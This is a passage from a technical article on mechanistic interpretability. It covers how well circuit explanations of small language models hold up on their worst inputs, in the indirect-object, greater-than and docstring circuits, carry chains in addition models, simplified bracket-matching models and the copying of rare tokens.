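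Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested that the components involved might activate only on certain inputs, but they found no pattern among the bad docstring prompts that they could confirm statistically. The `file` problem comes more from one patch prompt than from a kind of difficult input. With matched pairs, it disappears from the ten worst cases, where the circuit usually chose another of the function's own parameters. Some of those divergences were still large.

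Greater-than did best. On mixed pairs, the circuit's top answer was the same as the model's even in the ten worst cases. These all had late years, such as 1694, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argued that one could have predicted this in advance. After 1694 only five endings are right (95 to 99), while after the patch prompt's 01 there are 98. If the model spread its probability evenly over the five and the circuit spread its own over the 98, the divergence would be

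$$\ln\frac{98}{5}\approx 3.0$$

That accounts for much, but not all, of the maximum of 5.31. Across the full sample, the circuit also did worst on the latest years.

The same reasoning does not predict the worst prompts among the matched pairs. The patch years there still end in 01, so late years should again be the worst, but the ten worst prompts have years ending in 20 or 80. After 1520, the model's top answers were 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's were 21, 23 and 22. The circuit gives valid years but seems to miss the model's preference for round numbers. The omission is small, with a maximum divergence of 0.60.

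### How much depends on the ablation

Matching the pairs cut the average IOI divergence from 5.15 to 0.59 without any change to the circuit. Miller and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they scored the IOI circuit by the percentage it recovered of the model's gap between the two names:

- Ablating single connections gave much higher scores than ablating whole components.
- Replacement values from one other prompt gave lower scores than averages over many prompts.
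- Ablating at every token gave lower scores than sparing the tokens at which each head is supposed to work.
- Averages over more patch prompts gave higher scores. The original study had used about seven per template.
- Scores were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

Averaging the gaps across prompts and then taking the percentage gave a lower score than taking a percentage for each prompt and averaging the percentages.

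Miller and colleagues concluded that there is no best circuit for a set of prompts until someone specifies the ablation. They showed this with a tiny network whose algorithm is known because it was compiled directly into the weights. One connection in it carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, so by that test the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, since the positions are the same there, so by that test it does not belong. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation to those who want only the choice of name. This matters for a worst-case test because, as the "them" answers show, a large divergence may come from a part of the task that the chosen ablation added.

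Wu, Tonin and Cevher, in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined extreme single-prompt faithfulness scores in GPT-2 small and another small model and judged them largely harmless. These scores divide the circuit's effect by the model's, so when the model's effect is close to zero, a slight mismatch becomes an enormous percentage. This may well account for the scores of tens of thousands of percent that Miller and colleagues reported. KL divergence does not divide by the model's effect, so the circuit's worst matched failures need another explanation.

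### Stricter tests of six circuits

A large divergence on a few prompts leaves open whether a circuit is any good overall. Shi and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, ran statistical tests on six circuits. These were the three above, an "induction" circuit for continuing a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, and two circuits that researchers had deliberately built into tiny networks. They set three strict requirements:

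- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining network has no statistical relation to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** the circuit has no superfluous connections.

The two built-in circuits passed all three tests, and the induction circuit passed independence and minimality. The docstring circuit passed only minimality, while the IOI and greater-than circuits passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

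The circuits did much better by less demanding standards. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

The greater-than circuit failed every strict test even though its worst cases were the mildest. This is possible because the equivalence test counts how often a circuit scores below the model, not by how much. A circuit that is very slightly worse on every prompt would fail the test but still do well in a search for large divergences. For a safety argument, the size of the worst failure is usually more relevant than a small, consistent shortfall.

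### Prompts in which both names repeat

Some evidence suggests that the IOI circuit generalizes further than its discoverers claimed. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts on which the method attributed to the circuit should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy" between "When John and Mary went to the store" and "John gave a drink to". Both names then occur twice, so a method that discards repeated names has none left to output. In another version, "Mary" occurs three times. They tested 200 prompts of each kind and measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong names.

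| Prompts | Model's gap | Circuit's gap | Circuit's gap ÷ model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model still preferred the right name on the new prompts, by about 89% to 11% when "Mary" occurred twice. The circuit did even better, with near-perfect accuracy. But it had become a worse explanation of the model because it did not reproduce the model's growing uncertainty.

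Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the ablation. The original circuit includes a path into the duplicate-detecting heads only from the second "John", and the ablation removes the corresponding paths from every other token. The heads receive no signal that "Mary" also repeats, so the circuit suppresses "John" every time. In the full model, several of the same heads attend about equally to both repeated names, which lowers the model's confidence in the right name.

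They then searched for new circuits for the new prompts. Each new circuit contained all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original, plus 10 more connections for each extra "Mary". These circuits recovered 77% and 78% of the model's gap. So the model seems to use the same heads for these prompts, and the original circuit fails because it lacks a few connections into them.

This is good evidence that a mismatch doesn't always mean the model has switched to another mechanism. It doesn't show whether the model switches on the kiss and necklace prompts, where only one name repeats and the original connections should be enough. The results are also averages over each kind of prompt, so they could hide a few badly explained prompts.

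### Objects, errors and larger models

Zhang and colleagues later came closer to testing the guess about objects. They studied 137 of GPT-2 small's IOI errors that the circuit reproduced only after they added attention heads it had omitted. They then replaced only the information that the added heads took from the gift with what those heads would have taken if the gift had been a "snack". This corrected the name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the substitution with the inhibition heads' output held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared.

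Information about the object can therefore reach the inhibition heads through parts of the model outside the original circuit and affect how strongly those heads suppress the repeated name. The matched pairs did not rule out this kind of interaction between object and names. But Zhang and colleagues could not tell which property of the object was responsible, so their result does not particularly support the idea about romance. They also studied prompts that the model got wrong, whereas the model answered all ten of the worst matched prompts correctly.

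The docstring results show that a circuit can match a model's answers at least as often when the model is wrong as when it is right. The four-layer model got 3,536 of 10,000 prompts wrong. Under mean ablation, the hand-built circuit gave the same answer as the model on 77.1% of the successes and 35.8% of the errors. A circuit from an automated search did much better on the errors, matching 69.4%, but somewhat worse on the successes, matching 65.6%.

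The gap between successes and errors also appears in larger models. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections in Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Errors made up 38% of the examples that Zhang and colleagues used to find this circuit, so rarity alone can't explain why it missed so many of them.

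Circuits at this scale also often fail when the wording changes. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao found separate circuits for several variants of IOI in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both circuits remained faithful on each other's prompts in only 3 of 14 pairs of variants, which suggests that a circuit depends partly on the inputs used to find it. Both models are still small by current standards.

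Sampling can show that a circuit fails somewhere, but even a million pairs cannot show that no worse input exists. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give a formula for how many samples are needed to bound a high percentile, a weaker guarantee than bounding the maximum. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring proof that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the model's at every point in a continuous region around chosen inputs. The proof assumes one fixed set of replacement values. The region covers small numerical changes to the chosen inputs, so a sentence with a different gift would generally need its own region.

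## An explanation of addition that predicted failures on long carries

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had to search for the prompts that the IOI circuit explains worst. With addition, we can work out in advance from the rules of arithmetic which inputs should be hard.

A language model writes a number from left to right, so it has to choose the first digit of a sum before writing the rest. That first digit can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. In 445 + 555, the tens and hundreds columns each sum to 9, so each passes on a carry only if it receives one. The units column sums to 10, so a carry runs through both columns and the answer is 1000. If either number ended in 4 instead, there would be no carry and the answer would be 999. People avoid this problem by starting with the units.

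### How rare long carries are

Two random digits can form 100 equally likely pairs. Ten of these pairs sum to 9, 45 sum to 10 or more, and 45 sum to 8 or less. The chance that a carry starts in a given column and passes through the next $k$ columns is therefore

$$0.45\times 0.1^k$$

This is 0.045 for one column, 0.0045 for two and 0.00045 for three, or about one sum in 2,200.

Average accuracy can therefore be high in a model that fails on long carries. In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) trained small diffusion models to add 32-digit numbers. These models can fill in the digits of an answer in any order. One training method produced a model that got 99.9% of ordinary sums right, but only 61.8% of sums with at least 12 consecutive columns whose two digits add to 9, and 2.6% of sums with at least 28 such columns in a row.

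They also tested LLaDA-8B, a much larger diffusion model, on 200 sums with runs of 28 such columns. It got 8.5% wrong when it first filled in the digits it was most confident about, and none when it had to start from the units. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the order in which the digits are written. But starting from the units doesn't always fix the problem. The small model with 2.6% accuracy reached only 3.0% that way.

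### The algorithm in a one-layer model

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a model with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers, and worked out how it did so. They divided addition into three basic subtasks, each of which uses a single column:

- **Base add:** add the two digits and drop any ten, so that 7 and 8 give 5.
- **Make carry:** check whether the digits sum to 10 or more.
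- **Make sum 9:** check whether they sum to exactly 9.

To produce the thousands digit of the answer, the model uses its heads as follows:

1. One head does the base addition for the thousands column.
2. Another reads the hundreds column and reports whether it sums to 10 or more, to 9, or to less.
3. The last reads the tens column and reports whether it sums to 10 or more.
4. The MLP, a small network that follows the attention heads in each layer, combines these results into a digit.

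The model adds a carry if the hundreds sum to 10 or more, or if they sum to 9 and the tens sum to 10 or more. No head reads the units column at this step. For the next digit of the answer, all three heads read one column further to the right.

Quirke and Barez tested the division of labour by mean ablation. Ablating the base-add head raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right digit, so lower is better. Quirke and Barez also proposed that the MLP stores an answer for each of the 60 possible combinations of head outputs, but they did not test this. They found that the model handles the first two digits of the answer somewhat differently, but did not work out how.

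### What the algorithm predicts

The algorithm works out the carry into each digit from only the two columns to its right, which is enough for 45 + 55. The tens sum to 9 and the units to 10, so it correctly outputs 1 as the hundreds digit. In 445 + 555, the two columns to the right of the thousands digit both sum to 9. The algorithm treats this as no carry and outputs 0000 instead of 1000.

Quirke and Barez found low loss on simple cases such as 45 + 55 and high loss on longer chains of carries such as 445 + 555. A second model, with a different random seed and optimiser, had the same strengths and weaknesses. They say they predicted the failure by analysis and then confirmed it by experiment, but they don't give an accuracy for long chains.

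The algorithm does imply an error rate, however. In a five-digit sum, a carry that passes through at least two columns must start in the units, tens or hundreds. The chance of such a carry is 0.45% for each starting column, and no two can happen in the same sum, so the algorithm should fail on 1.35% of random sums. A later paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), reports that a one-layer model of this kind got 12,621 sums per million wrong, or 1.26%. This is close to the predicted rate, if the test sums were random.

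The same comparison helps settle a disagreement between the two studies. The later study describes the one-layer model as using only base addition and single carries, and says it answers 555 + 446 with 0901. An algorithm that looks back only one column would give that answer, while the two-column algorithm would give 0001. But the one-column algorithm would fail on about 17% of random five-digit sums, far more than the measured rate.

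### Why the loss by subtask missed the failure

Quirke and Barez also reported the final training loss for different kinds of question.

| Question requires | Share of training data | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Base addition only | 61% | 0.021 |
| A carry | 33% | 0.001 |
| A carry through a column that sums to 9 | 6% | Below 0.001 |

These figures seem to contradict the prediction, because the group that should be hardest has the lowest loss. Quirke and Barez call the figures "not very informative", since the groups differ so much in size. The last group also includes both 45 + 55, which the algorithm gets right, and 445 + 555, which it gets wrong. If the figures come from the last training step, which used 64 questions, the group contained about four questions and quite possibly no long chain.

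The training loss is more informative. It fluctuated much more for the last group than for the others, as one would expect if only some batches contained a long chain. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, saw the same noisy curve in their one-layer model, where each head concentrated on three adjacent digits.

### The third state, "uncertain"

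Quirke and colleagues tried to train models without this weakness. In the 2026 text of their study, they modified 60% of the training questions to include more hard cases, mainly by changing digits so that more columns sum to 9. This was not enough for a one-layer model. More long chains made training faster but did not reduce the loss. Adding a fourth or fifth attention head did not reduce it either, but adding a second layer did.

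That fits the idea that the one-layer model failed on long carries because it lacked the means to resolve them, not because it had too little training on them. It also suggests that the limit on how many columns the model can attend to at once is not the whole problem, because extra heads should have eased that limit.

Twenty-nine of the 46 models in the study made fewer than ten errors per million questions. They included 13 of the 16 models trained only on addition, which handled numbers of up to 13 digits.

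The explanation for these models gives each column one of three states. A column that sums to 10 or more has state 1, because it definitely produces a carry. A column that sums to 8 or less has state 0. A column that sums to 9 is uncertain, written U, because it produces a carry only if it receives one. (The units column can't receive one, so there a 9 counts as 0.) To combine a column with the one to its right, the model follows a simple rule:

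$$\mathrm{TriAdd}(X,Y)=\begin{cases}Y & \text{if } X=U\\ X & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In other words, the left column decides if it can, and otherwise the question passes to the right. For 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens are both U, so combining them still gives U. Combining that with the units gives 1, so a carry leaves the hundreds column and the leading digit is 1. The remaining digits follow from base addition and the resolved carries:

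| Column | Digits | State | Carry received | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | None | None | 1 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 = 9 | U | 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9 | U | 1 | 0 |
| Units | 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For 445 + 554, the units column has state 0, so every carry is 0 and the answer is 0999. The algorithm is correct for numbers of any length, and Quirke and colleagues' Python version made no errors in a million additions, but this doesn't establish whether the models follow it.

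### Tests by kind of question

Quirke and colleagues first ran an automated search for components that do each subtask. A component here is an attention head or MLP at one token position. In all 27 accurate models that could add, the search found every required subtask in a position where the algorithm could use it.

They then examined four models more closely, replacing activations with those from another sum that differed only in the deciding carry. This changed only the answer digit that depended on the carry, while replacements from sums with the same carry left that digit unchanged. These results are the most direct evidence that the models resolve long carries as the explanation describes.

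The researchers also tested whether the mapped components are enough by themselves. In a five-digit addition model, they kept 48 of 152 components and mean-ablated the others. The reduced model retained 94% of the original accuracy, or 62% with resample ablation, which is harsher. A random set of 48 components retained none of the accuracy under either method.

They repeated the test with mean ablation on two mixed models, which can both add and subtract:

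| Kind of question | Six-digit mixed model | Eight-digit mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Subtraction with a positive answer | About 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Subtraction with a negative answer | About 0.37 | 0.66 |

Even the 0.94 for addition is an average over sums with short and long carries. Long chains like those the one-layer model failed on occur in only 1.35% of random five-digit sums, so the reduced model could fail on all of them and still score 0.94. The deciding-carry test makes this less likely, but a score for each chain length would show whether it happens.

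*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) separates results by type of carry in two-layer models that add three-digit numbers. When Kruthoff ablated the last MLP, accuracy on the first answer digit fell to 0.14 on sums with a simple carry into that column, and to 0.12 on sums where the carry first passed through a column whose digits sum to 9. Nearly all the wrong digits were exactly one too small. The claim that this MLP adds the carry therefore held equally well for both types, though even the harder type passes through only one such column.

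### The missing subtraction components

Quirke and colleagues traced the shortfall on subtraction to attention heads in the last layer that their map had left out. Just as a column in addition may carry, a column in subtraction may need to borrow from the column to its left. If its two digits are equal, whether it must borrow depends on the columns to its right. The omitted heads pass the result of this calculation to the answer.

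The search had overlooked them because it removed components one at a time. In the six-digit model, three heads share the work, so removing any one of them makes almost no difference. Replacing the activations of all three together changed the answer digit every time.

Adding about ten of the missing components to the map raised the subtraction scores to at least 0.94. Random components had little effect until about 80 were added. This is good evidence that the map was incomplete and that subtraction didn't need a different explanation. However, the researchers chose which components to add after seeing which digits failed, and they tested only one training run of each model.

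Models for longer numbers were harder to explain. They resolved the carry later, and their components overlapped more, so removing single components revealed less. At 10 to 13 digits, probes no longer clearly showed where the carry came from. Some models were also less accurate, including a 13-digit mixed model that got 4,164 subtractions per million wrong. Even these models have only about ten million parameters, and Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large language models add in the same way.

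### Carry errors in language models

Language models do have trouble with similar sums. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that the models look only one column ahead and guess when that column sums to 9. They tested this on three-digit sums, with 100 questions of each type. Two older models that write one digit at a time, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, got the first digit right at least 99% of the time when looking one column ahead was enough. When the tens digits summed to 9, Mistral's accuracy was 77% with a carry from the units and 71% without one, and Gemma's was 81% with a carry and 86% without.

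The explanation correctly predicted which sums would be hard, but not how accurate the models would be on them. They did better than the 50% expected from guessing, so they must have had some further information. Baeumel and colleagues also predicted an overall first-digit accuracy of 97.4%, close to what they measured, but that figure treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. A sum of 9 occurs 10% of the time, so the proposed method should get about 95%.

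*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that allows for partial information. It treats the column sums to the right of a digit as a decimal number whose whole part is the carry. For the leading digit of 445 + 555, this number is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 1, so the carry is 1. For 445 + 554 it is 0.999, so the carry is 0. A model that estimates the number with a small random error will often confuse these two cases, but will rarely make a mistake when the number is near 0.5 or 1.5.

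Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, with sums of three 10-digit numbers. Off-by-one errors were most common near whole numbers and least common halfway between them. The predicted curve had an R² of 0.80. They fitted the size of the random error to the same data, but the theory fixed the positions of the peaks in advance. This mechanism differs from a chain of uncertain states, although both make long runs of 9s hard.

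Larger models also made borderline carry errors. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several models to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. In most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, it carried from a column that summed to 9 or failed to carry from one that summed to 10, including any incoming carry in the sum. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often shifted one number relative to the other, which an analysis of carries would not predict. Newer models have replaced all three, and a model that runs code can usually avoid these errors.

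### Why addition is a favourable case

In arithmetic, researchers can define the hard inputs before training or examining a model. They can also calculate how common these inputs are, generate as many as they need and check every answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy separately for sums with no carry, sums with an isolated carry, sums with a carry chain across every column, and sums that only look as if they have a long chain. Nesting depth gives a similar scale of difficulty for bracket matching.

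Because sums can be checked, we also know that the one-layer model gets 445 + 555 wrong. The algorithm in the explanation gives a wrong answer too, so the model's error doesn't count against the explanation.

Even in arithmetic, though, researchers did not foresee every hard input. When Quirke and colleagues had an early model subtract a number from itself, it answered −000000 instead of +000000. Two random six-digit numbers are identical in only about one in a million questions.

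## Simplified models of bracket matching on deeper nesting

Quirke and Barez explained how a model does addition by describing an algorithm. Researchers often instead simplify a model's activations until a person can read them, for example by plotting them in two dimensions, and treat the simplified version as an explanation of the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such simplified models still behave like the originals on new bracket patterns, deeper nesting and unfamiliar programming languages.

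### Three ways to simplify attention

An attention head compares a list of numbers for the current token, called the query, with a list for each earlier token, called the key. It draws most of its information from the tokens whose keys match the query best. In the bracket models each list has 32 numbers, which is too many to inspect directly. Friedman and colleagues tried three simplifications:

- They collected the keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these vary most. They then kept the first few directions and discarded the rest. (Keeping all 32 would change nothing.)
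- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its nearest cluster.
- They gave all of the head's attention to the single best-matching token. Unlike the other two, this simplification doesn't depend on any data.

Researchers can simplify what one component of a model computes, leave the rest unchanged, and run the simplified model on any input to check whether its answer matches the original's. Circuit ablation allows a similar check, but it removes components instead of simplifying them.

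### The bracket language and the test sets

The models learned a language with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. Suppose a model has read the following six tokens. The depth at each token is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets.

| Token | [ | ( | ) | { | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If the next token is a closing bracket, it has to be }. The latest opening bracket is a round one, but it is already closed. The one to close next is the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which is 2.

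Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer models, with one attention head per layer, on 200,000 sentences of this language. Plots of the simplified activations suggested that the models use roughly the method above. The first layer works out the depth, and the second uses it to find the matching bracket. A head can work out depth by averaging. If each opening bracket counts as $s_i=+1$ and each closing bracket as $s_i=-1$, the average over the first $t$ tokens is

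$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}s_i=\frac{\text{depth at }t}{t}$$

The researchers applied the three simplifications to the second layer's head and compared the results with the original on several test sets of 20,000 sentences each. The "seen structures" set uses the same patterns of opening and closing brackets as the training data, but with different bracket types. For example, [()] and ({}) have the same structure. Two other sets contain structures that don't occur in the training data, one with sentences of up to 32 tokens and the other with longer sentences. The last set contains more deeply nested sentences, from a version of the language that allows nesting up to 20 levels deep. To make the task demanding, the researchers measured accuracy only on closing brackets at least 10 positions after their matching opening brackets.

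### Where the simplified models went wrong

| Test sentences | Original model's accuracy | Few directions or clusters | One-token attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Perfect or nearly so | Close match to the original | Close match |
| Unseen structures | Nearly perfect | Worse match | Close match |
| Greater depth | About 75% | Worse match | Slightly more accurate than the original |

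With only four of the 32 directions, the simplified model gave the same answer as the original almost 100% of the time on seen structures, but it often gave a different answer on unseen structures, where the original still got nearly everything right. A researcher who tested only seen structures could reasonably conclude that four directions explain the head.

One of the strongest directions in the keys and queries separates odd depths from even ones. When the simplified head made mistakes on short sentences with unseen structures, it tended to attend to a token too early in the sentence, usually an even number of positions away from the right one. The simplification had kept the distinction between odd and even depths but lost some of the finer information about depth.

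On the deeper sentences, Friedman and colleagues compared the original model with a simplified version that kept eight directions. Both made more mistakes as the nesting got deeper, and at shallower depths both tended to attend to brackets two levels too high or too low. Their accuracy differed most at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, where the original often succeeded and the simplified model did not. The eight directions therefore help explain the original's mistakes at depths within the training range, but not its success at depths 11 and 12.

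One-token attention failed in the opposite direction, by removing a cause of some of the original's errors. On deep sentences, the original sometimes gives the right bracket more attention than any other token but still spreads a lot of attention over the rest. If the right bracket gets 40% and two brackets of another type get 30% each, the head's output may favour the wrong type. One-token attention would give the right answer because it keeps only the token with the most attention.

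A simplified model that scores higher than the original still counts as a failure, as the IOI circuit did on prompts where both names repeat. Someone relying on the four-direction model would expect the original to fail on new structures that the original handles well, while someone relying on one-token attention would expect it to succeed on some deep sentences that it gets wrong. Comparing accuracies alone can also hide much of the disagreement. If the original were right on 75% of predictions and a simplified model on 77%, there could be anywhere from 2% to 48% of predictions on which only one of them was right.

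### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that predict the next character of computer code. The models had four layers with four heads each and were trained on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. The researchers tested them on new Java functions of the same depth, deeper Java functions, and JavaScript, PHP and Go functions of the same depth as the training data. They simplified one head at a time by keeping only a few directions, and counted how often the prediction stayed the same on characters the original model had predicted correctly.

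Agreement was lower on the unfamiliar languages than on Java. The difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification (p ≤ 0.005), although each test compared averages from only three training runs. Overall, there was no discernible gap on deeper Java functions. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in real code the surrounding text often indicates which bracket comes next, so the model doesn't need to track depth precisely. Their results for closing brackets alone support this explanation. Agreement on those brackets fell in deeper functions, and the gap grew somewhat when they reassigned the bracket types at random and added more types.

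The gaps between languages were largest for predictions that require a precise rule, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function. They were smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, to 16 of its 64 directions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. An average over all characters would show less damage because many of them are spaces or parts of keywords.

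### Harder inputs or a new distribution?

These gaps do not necessarily come from a shift in distribution, because an input can be hard even when it comes from the same process as the training data. An explanation that fails on such inputs is wrong about cases it was meant to cover. If it fails only on inputs from a new distribution, with properties that the training process never or almost never produces, its defenders can argue that it was never meant to apply there.

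This defence doesn't work for the unseen structures. Five pairs of brackets can form 42 structures, but 15 pairs can form about 9.7 million, so long structures almost never repeat. The seen-structures set therefore contains only short sentences, the longest having 30 tokens. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh sentences from the training distribution, almost all had unseen structures, and the results were nearly identical to those for long sentences with unseen structures. Those long sentences are the normal case, and the simplified models did well only on the seen-structures set, which is unusual even though it served as the "in-distribution" test.

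This is worse for the simplified models than a failure under distribution shift would be, because the researchers had fitted the four directions to training sequences and the result was unreliable on new sequences of the same kind. The original model got nearly all of the new sequences right, so they weren't hard for it.

The objection is much stronger for the deeper sentences. Depths above 10 never occur in training and are also difficult for the original model, so the experiment can't separate the effects of novelty and difficulty. A cleaner test would use a model trained on data in which deep nesting is rare but present.

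Novel inputs don't always produce a gap between the simplified model and the original. Friedman and colleagues also trained models to turn instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. They found no discernible gap when the test instructions used a verb in new combinations, and a small but consistent gap when the sequences were longer than in training. Together with the Java results, this suggests that novelty matters less than whether the answer depends on details that the simplification discards.

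Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help. For example, clusters built only from shallow sentences have no centre for depth 15. But more varied data may not help singular value decomposition, which keeps the directions with the most variation, because a direction can vary little overall and still matter for a few difficult inputs. Better data also can't fully solve the problem, since one-token attention used no data and still misrepresented the original model on deep sentences.

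### Later work on bracket matching

Some later explanations of bracket matching did predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, which makes the circuits easier to trace. In one model they found a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold.

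An average of this kind shrinks as the text gets longer. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens, but 0.01 among 200. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat a very long nested list as a flat one, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also got the sparse model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment. As with the one-layer account of addition, they could use the explanation to predict inputs on which the model would fail.

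Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training data fit two possible rules for validity, either that the brackets nest properly or only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The rules give different answers for strings such as `)(`, which the models saw only in testing. Models whose attention picked out nesting violations on ordinary inputs were more likely to apply the nesting rule to these strings.

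But this attention did not always cause the behaviour it predicted. When Li and colleagues forced the heads to attend equally to all earlier tokens, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average. Accuracy on the new strings often changed substantially, and it rose in models with one common type of nesting-related head. The effects on the two kinds of string had a correlation of only 0.24, so an ablation on typical inputs is poor evidence of what a component does on unusual ones.

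In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) replaced small models with short programs, including some that count brackets. They required a program to reproduce all of the model's scored predictions on at least 90% of inputs. The method often worked for models that could handle inputs longer than those in training, but not for models that couldn't, so it is more promising for explaining success than failure.

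### Larger models

Language models with billions of parameters also make errors on deeper nesting, though the ones studied are now old. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, from GPT-2 small to CodeLlama-7b, on short lines of code that needed one to four closing brackets. All seven were perfect with one and two, but most had low accuracy with three and four. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 attention heads, 27 reached 70% accuracy for just one of the four bracket counts, six for two, and only one for all four. An explanation based on shallow examples could therefore easily include heads that don't help on deeper ones. The head that worked for all four was right almost 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the whole model, so it can't by itself explain the model's errors.

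Evidence on simplified replacements at this scale is more mixed. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced attention patterns in models of up to three billion parameters with short Python programs. They fitted the programs to simple children's stories and tested the models on six question-answering benchmarks. Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads did little harm. But deleting the same heads worked about as well, up to roughly half of the heads in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama-1.1B. Much of the apparent success therefore came from replacing heads that had little effect on benchmark performance. The benchmark scores also measure accuracy, not whether each answer stayed the same.

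Yu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation*, came closer to the original effect in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They replaced several of its layers with a substitute that needs less computation, and trained the substitute either to reproduce the replaced layers' output or to predict the next token well. Training on next-token prediction gave better results on familiar text but worse results in all nine comparisons on text from other distributions, so choosing by average performance on familiar text would have picked the method that held up worse. The paper aimed to reduce computation, not to explain the model, and it compared the methods by prediction loss instead of agreement with the original model. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that closely imitating a model's parts doesn't guarantee a close match to the whole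 model.

The best positive evidence comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and started from known mechanisms for tasks such as indirect object identification (IOI). In their main method, they take the activations that should carry the key information from a new input and insert them into the model's runs on other inputs that it handles correctly. If the outputs change as the mechanism predicts, they treat the model's answer to the new input as probably right.

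This method predicted correctness best on 8 of 10 test sets with altered wording, languages or formats. In one task, the model had to say whether a price fell within a range. On prices in the original currency format, an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for this method. When Huang and colleagues changed the format, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.627, while their method's fell only to 0.856.

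## Circuits for copying common and rare tokens

The deeply nested brackets were both new to the model and hard for it. Bayat Makou and colleagues isolated rarity by using one simple task, copying a word from earlier in the prompt, and changing only how common the words were in the training data.

### The task and the models

Each prompt is a string of unrelated words: a five-word prefix, a target word, ten filler words, and the same prefix again. The model should then give the target. In a shortened version, "lamp river stone chair … lamp river stone" should continue with "chair". Previous-token heads and induction heads, which also appear in the IOI circuit, do most of the copying. The induction heads find the earlier prefix and copy the word that followed it.

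The researchers studied five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's training text of about 300 billion tokens is public, so they could count how often each word occurs in it. They used only lowercase words that form a single token and sorted them into four frequency bands. Each band has 703 words and the same mix of word lengths. Frequencies vary about 3.5-fold within a band, so the rarest words are up to 150 times rarer than the most common. A fifth control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

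Even a rare word that makes up one in a million tokens occurs about 300,000 times in this training text. The researchers tested a still rarer band separately, without matching word lengths, because it had only 97 suitable words.

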